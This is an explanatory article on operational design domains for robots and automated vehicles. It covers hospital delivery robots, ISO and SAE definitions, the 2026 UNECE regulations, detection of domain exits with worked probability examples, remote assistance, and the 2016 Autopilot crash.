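# Operational Design Domains and the Constraining of Environments to Make AI Deployable

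## Why a machine's ability depends on its surroundings

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote an essay on whether machines would manage corporations. In it he also considered how an animal or a device can behave effectively in a complicated and changing setting. He wrote, "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." Designers can build a machine flexible enough to handle whatever turns up, or they can make its surroundings simpler and more stable until a less flexible machine will do.

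Robots and driverless cars usually work well in some places and badly in others, so their engineers now state in advance the conditions they designed the system for, such as particular streets, speeds below a set limit, and no snow. They call these conditions an operational design domain, or ODD.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's sentence and illustrates it with the crossing of North America. The early western explorers walked and climbed, because human legs can cope with rough country as they find it. Once enough people were moving west to make it worthwhile, railway companies laid track. A steam locomotive is fast and hauls a great deal, but it works only where someone has first removed almost all the variation from its path.

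Langlois mentions that the explorers went by river where a suitable one existed. A boat cannot cross a mountain, but its owner can use it only where there is already water, without improving the boat or digging a canal. Simon's sentence does not treat this as a separate option. An operator can therefore restrict where a machine works, alter the place where it works, or widen what it can handle. Declaring an ODD is a form of restriction. These approaches can also be combined, as when railway companies altered the land and then ran their trains only on the altered strip.

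Surroundings limit what a machine can perceive and what it can physically do. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance on the safety of autonomous road vehicles, gives an example of each. A car's cameras may work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle, and the car may need a much longer distance to brake on water or ice. The same equipment is adequate at noon on dry tarmac, so a statement that the car "can drive safely" is incomplete unless it includes where and when.

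### A meal cart in a hospital corridor

According to Scripps, ten robotic carts help carry meal trays around its hospital in La Jolla, California. The robot collects a loaded cart at the kitchen, travels along corridors, and takes a lift to the ward. On the way, it must deal with doors, beds parked against the wall, and visitors who have never encountered a robot before.

The most obvious way to make a machine's surroundings manageable is to restrict where it can go. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *AGV and AMR System Design Manual* (2023) sets design rules for automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots in the department's hospitals. Existing safety codes for these robots rely heavily on trained staff, and a hospital cannot train its visitors and patients. The department therefore keeps the robots out of areas where patients, visitors and general staff would normally be.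 On patient floors, the robots' lifts open into locked lobbies, where the robots leave and collect carts.

This makes the robot's problem far smaller, but somebody still has to take the cart out of the lobby and bring the tray to the patient's bedside. The designers also cannot rely completely on the restriction. The department tells them to assume that patients could turn up in most accessible parts of the building, so each vehicle must carry object sensors on all four sides and stop at least twelve inches short of any stationary object in its path.

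A fixed route is a milder restriction. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital pharmacy where staff load infusions into a delivery robot and enter the destination, and the robot drives there along a preprogrammed route. The robots took over a substantial part of the deliveries that people used to make by hand.

Most of the Veterans Affairs manual, however, concerns the second lever, altering the building so that the robot needs very little judgement. Designers must mark the robot's path on the floor, with a boundary wide enough for the vehicle and its load, and the vehicle may not stray more than half an inch from that path. They must leave about half a metre of clearance on either side, except at places such as doorways, where the vehicle slows down. Doors that open into the path need interlocks so that they don't swing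 into a passing vehicle. Illuminated signs and audible alarms warn people at crossings, and the robots normally have their own lifts.

The machine also has very little ability of its own. The department forbids the vehicles to steer around a person, a bed or a drip stand, because that would bring them face to face with patients, and it makes hospital staff responsible for keeping the path clear. A misplaced trolley therefore delays lunch until someone moves it. If a vehicle stops because it has touched something, it may not restart until staff have found out what happened. The alterations to the building must also be precise. According to the manual, the system may fail if a space is one inch too small, and the robot planners have to finish their drawings before the architects finish theirs. These alterations help only in the building that paid for them, so the same robot is no more capable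 than before in an unaltered hospital.

In *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that service robots need a building without barriers, an expensive connection to its doors and lifts, or dedicated human helpers. They therefore adapted the robot instead of the building, giving it wheels, an arm, and software for using doors and lifts built for people.

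Riding a lift takes the robot many steps. It checks whether people are waiting and lets them go first. It finds the buttons with a camera, pushes one with its arm until a force sensor registers contact, and uses a laser scanner to detect the gap when the door opens. It then has six seconds to get in. Inside, it presses the button for its destination and works out which floor it has reached by timing the interval between the lift speeding up and slowing down.

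The team tested the robot in a three-storey care home for the elderly and in a university office building, on transport and messaging tasks similar to meal delivery. In the care home it completed 70 of 79 tasks, or 88.6%. Its success rates on individual skills were higher, at 94.8% for doors and 93.2% for lift rides. But as Schulze and colleagues point out, the success rate of a whole task is the product of the rates of its parts. On those figures, and if failures are independent, a trip with one door and one lift ride should succeed about 88% of the time (0.948 × 0.932). With three doors and two rides, the figure falls to about 74%.

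The robot could not get through self-closing doors because it has only one arm and cannot hold a door open while it drives through. Other doors open only on a trigger signal. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* reports a field test at Tartu University Hospital in which a robot carrying samples from intensive care to the laboratory had to pass two such doors, one of them triggered by a radio tag. A stronger arm would not open these doors, so someone has to give the robot a tag or connect it to the door.

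Even this more capable robot could work only in a building that the team had already mapped. They recorded the width and opening direction of every door and manually added awkward objects such as handrails to the map. This took only a few hours for a three-storey building, much less time than a refit, but it prepared the robot for that building alone. Schulze and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately because they wanted a reliable service in a known place and saw no need for a robot that could open any door in the world.

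Their two test sites also allow a comparison of the same robot in two settings. In the office building it completed only 32 of 40 tasks, or 80%. The care home has short corridors with clear edges and junctions, which help a robot match its laser scans to its map. The office building has long, featureless hallways and wide open spaces, and the robot often had to travel up to 100 metres. With so few trials, chance alone could account for the gap of nearly nine points. The failures are stronger evidence that the setting mattered. Twice in the office building the robot got its own position wrong, failed to detect that the lift had opened, and kept calling it until a person stepped in.

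### Learned systems and distribution shift

Many of the components that robots and cars use to perceive the world are learned. A training program adjusts a model's numerical settings until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples, so nobody has to write rules for what a door looks like. Training this way makes the model sensitive to its surroundings.

The training examples come from some distribution of situations, P. Training makes the model's average error over P small, and a test on fresh examples from P gives a fair estimate of that error. If the situations in use follow a different distribution, Q, the average error may be much larger, because training did not correct the model's outputs for situations that are common in Q but rare or absent in P. Researchers call the difference between P and Q distribution shift. It is especially troublesome because a model usually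 returns an answer for an unfamiliar input, just as it does for a familiar one.

The door-opening robot, for example, uses a small neural network to estimate the positions of the door's hinge and handle from laser scans. This worked well when the robot drove up to a closed door and reached for the handle. In fifteen approaches to each of four doors, the position of the hand at any one door varied with a standard deviation of less than four millimetres. The estimates became unstable when the robot was very close to the door or between the posts of the frame, positions from which Schulze and colleagues had included no scans in the training data. Since the hand must travel in an arc around the hinge, a wrong estimate of the hinge's position shifted the arc. The force on the arm then passed its safety threshold, and the robot had to stop and try again, giving up after the third attempt.

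The building and the door were the same, but the robot had moved a short distance to a place that its training data did not cover. A distribution shift can therefore occur without a change as large as a new city or a snowstorm.

All three levers could address this fault, but not equally well. Restriction would mean keeping the robot out of doorways, which defeats its purpose. A motorised door would remove the problem at that door. Adding scans recorded from inside door frames to the training set would widen the range of conditions the detector can handle. The team instead tried to widen that range with a geometric check on the network's estimates, but contradictory estimates still occurred. More data also has limits, since it may teach a car to recognise ice but will not shorten the distance the car needs to stop on it.

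### The SAE levels of driving automation

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines six levels of automation by how they divide the work between the person and the system. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, with warnings or momentary help at most. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system drives and watches the road, and the person may look away but must be ready to take over, typically within several seconds of a request. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to watch or stand ready, because the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Level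 5 is the same as Level 4 except that its domain is unlimited.

In a summary chart, SAE International (2021) describes Level 3 and 4 features as driving "under limited conditions" and a Level 5 feature as driving "under all conditions". A reseller's listing for a newer edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), uses the more careful phrase "all conditions in which humans can drive" for Level 5. Under that wording, a flood that would stop any human driver may stop a Level 5 car too.

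The automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have several features at different levels. The level also gives a buyer little information about where a feature works, so Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* describes a feature by both its level and its domain. Its example is a Level 4 parking feature that works only within a campus's geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

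A higher level of automation can thus come with a smaller domain, and carmakers have found that this matters to customers. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The narrow domain was one reason, along with high cost, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. Both companies are now introducing advanced Level 2 systems, which regulators let them offer much more widely, provided the driver keeps watching the road.

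## What an operational design domain is and how one is written

A buyer of a Level 3 system may only need to know that it works in good weather on approved motorways. An engineer testing it also needs to know how many millimetres of rain an hour still count as good weather, and whether roadworks put an approved road outside the ODD. Standards bodies have therefore developed a common definition of the ODD, a catalogue of the attributes that describe one, and machine-readable file formats.

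### The SAE definition

The 2021 version of SAE standard J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the set of operating conditions that a developer "specifically designed" a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, to handle. Most documents on the subject borrow their definition from this standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which also sets out the six levels of automation. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that publishes standards for vehicle testing, reprints the 2021 wording in its concept paper for an ODD language.

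The word "feature" means that an ODD applies to one function of a car. A car with a motorway pilot and a parking pilot therefore has two ODDs, one for each feature. A motorway feature that works both day and night has a single ODD that includes both, and ASAM corrects the common mistake of saying it has "multiple ODDs".

J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed" to function, so an ODD describes what the developer intended. A car might get through a snowstorm that its developer never planned for, but the snowstorm would still be outside its ODD. The car might also crash on a clear day that is well inside its ODD. Some documents describe the ODD as the conditions in which a vehicle can drive safely, but the J3016 definition does not contain the word "safely". A developer who publishes an ODD still has to prove that the car works in those conditions.

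The rest of the definition gives examples: "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". A motorway pilot, for example, may need a road with lane markings and no pedestrians. The phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves the list open. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, keeps only the opening part as the definition and moves the examples into a note.

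### The ISO catalogue of attributes

With an open list of attributes, two developers can describe the same road in different terms, and either can leave out a condition such as fog. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, provides a tree of attributes with three main branches. It drew on a 2020 British specification, which BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) has replaced with advice on applying the ISO standard.

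The first branch, scenery, covers things that stay in place. It includes zones, junctions, roundabouts, temporary structures and the drivable area, which ISO divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the tree as code in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. In their version, a lane's markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or missing, and the lane itself may be for general traffic, buses, trams, cyclists or emergency vehicles. Traffic lights and movable bridges also count as scenery, although they change state.

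The second branch covers environmental conditions: air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates in the air, illumination and connectivity. Connectivity is included because a vehicle that depends on a data link can be outside its ODD on a street where the link drops out, even in good weather.

The third branch, dynamic elements, covers traffic agents (anyone who uses the road or the pavement beside it) and the automated vehicle itself. The main entry for the automated vehicle is its speed.

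ISO also sets rules for writing an ODD. Each statement includes values, excludes them, or makes them conditional on something else, and the boundaries must be objective. For example, an ODD could limit traffic to a maximum number of vehicles per minute, but not to "light traffic."

Suppose a company builds a low-speed shuttle for a university campus, where it will drive a loop of 20 numbered road segments. Its ODD, with invented numbers, might look like this:

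| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Location | Segments 1 to 20 of the campus loop |
| Lanes | At least 3 metres wide, with clear markings |
| Junctions | Roundabouts and junctions with traffic lights |
| Road surface | Paved, dry or wet, free of ice and snow |
| Rain | None, or up to 5 mm an hour |
| Light | Daylight, or night with street lighting |
| Visibility | At least 100 metres |
| Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians |
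| Shuttle's speed | Up to 20 km/h when dry, up to 12 km/h in rain |
| Combined condition | No operation in rain at night |

### Permitted combinations

An ODD is a set of permitted combinations of attribute values, although the table presents it as a list of ranges. Let *V*ᵢ be the set of all possible values of the *i*th attribute, for *i* from 1 to *n*. A full description of the circumstances takes one value from each set and has the form *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The ODD is a subset *D* of the product *V*₁ × *V*₂ × … × *V*ₙ, which contains all such descriptions. If the permitted values of each attribute did not depend on the values of the others, *D* would contain every combination of permitted values, and a list of ranges would describe it completely.

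The last two rows of the table break this pattern. Daylight and lit night are both permitted, as are dry weather and light rain, but *D* contains only three of the four combinations because the developer has ruled out rainy nights. The speed *v* must satisfy *v* ≤ 20 when the rainfall *r* is zero, and *v* ≤ 12 when 0 < *r* ≤ 5. If light rain starts in daylight while the shuttle is travelling at 18, the shuttle is outside its ODD until it slows to 12. The shuttle can't correct violations of most other rows itself, since it can't widen a lane or switch on the street lights.

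The developer may have thousands of simulated test drives and must determine whether each one lies inside *D*. Software can do this if it can read the ODD. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a free data model with exchange formats, on 3 April 2025. According to the concept paper that preceded it, engineers wanted such a format so they could see which parts of an ODD no test had covered, find out which test scenarios enter or leave the ODD when it changes, and write scenarios that straddle its boundary. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that a Volkswagen engineer told an ASAM seminar in 2026 how the company is implementing OpenODD at its affiliate MOIA America.

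Skoglund and colleagues instead used Pkl, a language Apple developed for managing the settings of its products. They built a template of the ISO tree in which each attribute has a type and often a permitted range. An engineer fills in the template to make an ODD, and the program rejects values that break the rules. Some attributes have a default value, but the direction of travel deliberately has none, so that an ODD for Britain cannot be set to right-hand traffic by default.

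In their example of one attribute depending on another, lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. Their printed code for lanes accepts only widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so every ODD made from it meets the rule without checking for trucks. That is safe, but it also excludes narrower lanes that a small shuttle could use. A fixed range could not enforce the ban on rainy nights, because any range strict enough to exclude the combination would also exclude either all rain or all nights. The ban needs a conditional statement, which engineers can write as a logical formula such as "not (rain and night)". A solver program can then check whether a given set of conditions satisfies the whole ODD.

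A format also needs a rule for attributes that the author left out. A restrictive definition includes only what the author has listed, while a permissive one includes everything the author has not excluded. Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive kind, in which engineers must specify the parameters explicitly. This is more cautious because a forgotten hazard falls outside the ODD, so the developer has not promised to handle it. It also makes the document longer, and forgetting to list something harmless, such as parked delivery vans, formally excludes most streets from the ODD.

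Neither convention helps if the author's catalogue lacks the relevant attribute. ASAM acknowledges that no catalogue can be exhaustive, because the world is open-ended. An ODD can therefore be complete only relative to its catalogue. It sets a sharp boundary for every attribute listed there, but none for circumstances the catalogue omits.

### Geofences, sites, current conditions and behaviours

A geofence can be one part of an ODD, though people often use "ODD" to mean the geofence alone. The campus loop is a geofence, and it fills only one row of the table. A shuttle on segment 7 in thick fog is outside the ODD even though it is still within the geofence. A company can also write an ODD that describes only kinds of road and weather, and keep a separate list of the streets where it runs a service.

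ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions at a deployment site. The target domain is the same for every vehicle that might run there. If the campus has snow for ten days a year, snow belongs to its target domain, whether or not the shuttle can drive in it. If *T* is the target domain, the operator should worry about the conditions that are in *T* but not in *D*. For the shuttle, these include snow, rainy nights and any lane with worn-out markings.

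ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. It says that the target domain will often contain more than the ODD, but later says that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the whole target domain. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what operators usually face and the second describes what they would need for uninterrupted service. Where the target domain extends beyond the ODD, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk, and the vehicle needs a fallback for when it meets conditions outside its ODD.

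The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, such as the road segment, the amount of rain and the pedestrians nearby. In the notation above, it is a single description *x*, and the vehicle is inside its ODD when *x* belongs to *D*. The vehicle can act on whether it is inside its ODD only if it can measure *x*. ISO 34503 does not specify requirements for this monitoring.

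An ODD also leaves out what the vehicle has to do. The shuttle's table includes pedestrians, so a tester knows to expect them, but it does not specify whether the shuttle should stop for someone standing at the kerb. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), three engineers at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, try to fill this gap in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. The paper lists 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for towns and five for freight hubs, where vehicles queue and dock. Motorway behaviours include merging and responding when another car cuts in, and urban ones include the unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic. Staying inside a geofence is listed as a hub behaviour, which makes sense because the vehicle has to act to stay within the boundary that the ODD sets.

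Shinde and colleagues then combine each behaviour with the relevant parts of the ODD to produce families of test scenarios. In their terms, a behaviour becomes a competency, which a tester can pass or fail, only when it comes with conditions and a standard of performance. Changing lanes, for example, becomes a competency when the test specifies rain, a speed of 105 kilometres an hour and a two-second target gap. The standard depends on the conditions, because the minimum gap grows in rain, darkness or fog. Shinde and colleagues present their list as an illustration and do not claim it is complete, and one of the cases below shows an omission.

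### Hard cases

Suppose heavy rain has stopped, the sky is clear, and segment 12 lies under 30 centimetres of water. The shuttle's table permits a wet surface, so the ODD, read literally, includes the flood. The developer did not intend this and could fix the wording with the kind of objective boundary ISO asks for, perhaps "water no deeper than 5 millimetres". But the shuttle might be unable to detect that boundary, because it is difficult for a camera to judge the depth of water from a reflective surface.

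The traffic light on segment 4 has lost power. The table permits "junctions with traffic lights" but does not specify whether the lights must be working. If the developer meant working lights, the failure puts the junction outside the ODD, so the shuttle does not need to be able to cross it but must stop or turn back. If the developer meant any lights, the junction is still inside the ODD, and the shuttle must be able to cross it among human drivers who also have no signal to follow. The definition of an ODD allows either design, so the author has to choose one and put the choice in writing.

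A police officer now arrives and waves the traffic through. The ODD already includes people in the road, so the table stays the same, but the shuttle must now obey the officer's gestures, even against a red light if the power returns. This case therefore belongs mostly to the list of behaviours, and the 21 behaviours in the August 2026 taxonomy do not include following a traffic officer's directions. A developer could exclude streets where someone is directing traffic, but officers tend to arrive without notice, so the shuttle would still have to recognise one to know that it had left its ODD.

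In the last case, a camera fails on a dry, bright street, and the surroundings still satisfy every row of the table. ISO covers such faults in an annex on operational design conditions, which add the state of the vehicle to the ODD. A broken wire clearly belongs to the vehicle's state, but mud on a lens is harder to classify because the cause is on the road and the effect is in the vehicle. The shuttle cannot see and must stop in either case, but the distinction matters to the safety engineer, who has to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. That takes weather and road records for failures caused by the surroundings, and equipment records for faults in the vehicle.

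### How many whole trips stay inside

An operator also wants to know how much service an ODD allows. Call a segment open when its conditions satisfy the ODD. Suppose each of the 20 segments is open 98% of the time, and that they close independently of one another. The shuttle can finish its loop only if all 20 are open when it reaches them, and the probability of that is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About a third of trips would encounter a closed segment, even though no single segment looks like a problem. For the shuttle to complete 95% of its loops, each segment would have to be open about 99.7% of the time.

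Independence is a poor assumption on a campus, where rain falls on all the segments at once. If every closure affected the whole loop, the shuttle could complete 98% of its trips. If instead a single road crew closed one segment at a time, each segment would still be closed for only 2% of the time, but the closures would never overlap, so at least one segment would be closed 40% of the time and only 60% of trips would succeed. If campus-wide storms caused half of each segment's closures and independent local problems caused the rest, the shuttle would complete about 81% of its trips, which is the 99% of time without storms multiplied by the chance that none of the 20 segments has a local closure.

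If each segment is open 98% of the time, the share of whole trips that can run could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 98%, and an operator who records only the average for each segment cannot tell which. The operator also needs to record which segments closed at the same time. Those records also help the operator decide what to spend money on. A detour around a blocked segment helps if closures are local, but not in a storm, when raising the rain limit from 5 millimetres to 10 would do more good.

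### The United Nations rules of 2026

Until recently an ODD was mainly an engineering document. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules that give it legal weight. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier to the car industry, explains why there are two. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle and other member countries recognise the approval. The other, a global technical regulation, is for countries that write the same technical requirements into their own law, which may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

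The manufacturer declares the ODD, and the other duties refer back to it. AUTOCRYPT says a system must be at least as safe within its defined ODD as a competent human driver. The proposal for the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after sale. According to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the draft relies more on these elements than on fixed tests with a pass mark. With few fixed tests, it matters more that the manufacturer defines the ODD precisely, because a vague boundary makes it hard to tell whether the evidence covers the whole ODD.

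Most of the detail on ODDs is in UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which explains the rules without adding obligations. It attaches the ODD to a feature of the driving system, as J3016 does. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering research group, would have the guidance recognise dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The shuttle's speed limit in rain is a dependency between values.

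Under draft UNECE wording, authorities may test the declared boundary themselves. They may vary the manufacturer's test conditions within the ODD and at its edges, and may also examine what the vehicle does when it leaves the ODD or is outside it. For the shuttle, a tester might increase the artificial rain from 4 millimetres an hour to 5 and then to 6.

The draft also separates the ODD from the area of operation. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer that wants to enter a new area whose conditions fall within the existing ODD might not have to change the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. But it must amend the safety case if the traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to comply with. The shuttle might therefore need no new ODD for a second campus in the same city, but would probably need new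 evidence for one across a border.

An amendment in WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that the manufacturer should watch for a new traffic density or new types of road user. It also corrects an earlier draft that had wrongly treated traffic behaviour as part of the ODD. The second campus could have the same lanes and weather as the first but twice as many bicycles, and a table that lists only "cyclists" would not show the difference. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists issues the drafters still have to work on, including how manufacturers must describe an ODD and what "area of operation" means.

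Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that after the forum votes for the text, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and may conclude that it cannot.

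According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum was due to consider a revised draft of the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. If both dates hold, authorities will be able to approve vehicles under the regulation for more than a month before they have agreed guidance on how to interpret an ODD.

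## What happens when conditions leave the domain

The campus shuttle's ODD permits rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour. If a storm brings 6 millimetres an hour, conditions are outside the ODD, which engineers call a domain exit. The shuttle has no driver, so it must detect the change and respond safely by itself.

### From sensing the conditions to recovering

The shuttle first gets its road segment from a satellite receiver and a map, its speed from the wheels, and an estimate of the rain from a windscreen sensor. Software then compares these values with the ODD. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the result can switch back and forth near a boundary. A shuttle that stopped at 5.1 millimetres and set off again at 4.9 might do so repeatedly during one shower. Designers can avoid this with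 two thresholds, so that the shuttle stops above 5 millimetres and restarts only below 4.

It is better for a vehicle to predict that it will leave its ODD than to discover that it has left, because it can then respond while still in conditions it was designed for. On a motorway, it must predict this early. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop. If its cameras first detect a closed lane at 100 metres, it must brake 50% harder, and the drivers behind have less time to react. To leave the motorway instead, it must know about the closure before it passes the last junction, which may be kilometres before the closure, beyond the range of its sensors. The operator therefore needs a list of planned closures as well as good cameras.

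When conditions leave the domain, a Level 3 system hands over to the person in the driving seat. A Level 4 system carries out the fallback itself, though it may also call for remote help. The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in a parking bay meets this definition more easily than stopping in a live traffic lane.

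Sometimes the system does not detect that it has left its domain. Brettin and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because the car may drive normally until a component fails, and only then need a safe stop that nobody designed for those conditions. Under SAE's standard, a sudden change, such as a burst of bad weather, does not necessarily count as an exit if the system can briefly continue operating.

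After a stop, the vehicle has to get moving again. It may be able to continue once the rain eases or a remote operator confirms that the road is clear, or someone may have to come and drive it away. German rules require a remote operator to assess the situation after such a stop. If the developer has planned only for the stop itself, other people have to deal with a vehicle blocking the road.

### Which conditions a vehicle can recognise

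Position, speed and time of day are easy to check because an instrument measures each one directly. Water depth is much harder because a camera shows only the surface, as in the flood on the campus loop. Road works are also hard to check because they have no standard appearance. A crew may use cones, barrels, signs or a parked lorry, and may move them overnight, which makes the map wrong.

Some closures move. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the "traffic break" that police use on Californian freeways, in which patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was confused the first time but slowed down anyway, reasoning that the police probably didn't want drivers to pass. A system without that background knowledge may treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

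Training a separate detector for every hard attribute would take enormous effort, so *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept both images and text. The team, most of whom work at Volkswagen, collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. The conditions included signs, road markings, scenery, weather, and circumstances that might cause trouble for a car, such as illegible signs. The researchers gave the models no training for the task and measured recall, the share of photographs for which a model named the correct condition.

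The wording of the request made a large difference. When GPT-4o received all 232 labels in one list, its recall was 40%. Splitting the task into five requests, each casting the model as an expert in one category, raised this to 59%. Detailed instructions for reasoning from the visible evidence raised it to 73%. Asking the model to re-evaluate its answers gave a recall of only 36%.

With the best method, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo-72B 45%. No category was close to solved, with a best score of 72% for road markings and 77% for weather. A real drive would probably be harder, since the photographs were chosen for clarity and mostly taken in daytime. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

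A second test used street photographs with fewer, more familiar categories. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, with 18% wrong. Ünal and colleagues concluded that the models could help engineers audit a route in advance, when a person can correct mistakes, but that a recall of 73% was too low for an onboard sensor that has to enforce an ODD. They also worried that false alarms could cause needless stops, which are dangerous in dense traffic.

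### How many alarms are genuine

Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose 1 journey in 1,000 meets a domain exit. The detector catches 99% of these and also raises a false alarm on 1% of the journeys that stay inside the ODD. In 100,000 journeys there are 100 exits, of which it catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 journeys. The share of alarms that are genuine is

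99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09.

About 91% of the alarms are false. Making the detector catch every exit would barely change this, because nearly all the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms genuine, but that is a demanding target for software that checks continuously. On a 20-minute journey with one check a second, even the 1% rate allows only about one false alarm in 120,000 checks, if errors on different checks are independent.

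Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. With the hypothetical detector, a fleet that size would stop 5,490 times a week, 4,995 of them needlessly, and would miss five real exits. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each Waymo blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve. If the needless stops took as long, they would total 1,665 hours a week.

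Whether a car should stop at an alarm depends on how much harm stopping would do. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *C* the expected harm from driving on after a real exit, and *S* the expected harm from stopping. The expected harm from driving on is *pC*, so stopping is better when *C* is greater than *S*/*p*. At *p* = 0.09, the harm from driving on must be more than about 11 times the harm from stopping. Stopping on an empty campus road easily meets that test because it does almost no harm. Stopping in a fast motorway lane may not, and the car might do better to slow down while it gathers more evidence.

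A person could also check the alarm. If a reviewer had the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the detector, and erred independently of it, the review would leave about 98 genuine alarms and 10 false ones in 100,000 journeys, so roughly 91% would be genuine. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the reviewer often sees the same scene through the same dirty camera lens.

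### What remote assistance adds

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the driving system information or advice, such as a suggested path around an obstacle, while the system continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle directly, so delay matters more. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres during a quarter-second delay.

Companies often describe remote help as a way to extend an ODD. Brettin and colleagues explain the difficulty with this using a car that cannot drive through road works on its own. It stops at the entrance and calls an operator, who guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through. The driving system is then without help in a place it was not designed for. The company may have a second mobile network as a backup, but it does not control the masts or the number of other people using them.

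Brettin and colleagues propose giving remote operation its own ODD. An operator could guide the car only in circumstances where a separate system, built for the purpose, could bring it to a minimal risk condition without the connection. This system would have a simpler job than driving the whole route, but it would have to work in places too difficult for the main driving system. Remote operation could therefore extend the service only to conditions the separate system could handle. They illustrate the idea with a worked example and have not tested it on the road.

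Automatic braking is a simpler alternative, but it may not be safe enough. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. A better system would take the traffic into account when choosing where to stop.

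### Autopilot and BlueCruise

Because a driver supervises a Level 2 system, its manufacturer can either enforce the ODD in software or ask the driver to respect it. Tesla relied heavily on drivers to keep Autopilot, its Level 2 system, within its ODD.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways without crossing traffic, but the driver could still use it on this road, which had junctions. The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board considered this a poor measure and recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for.

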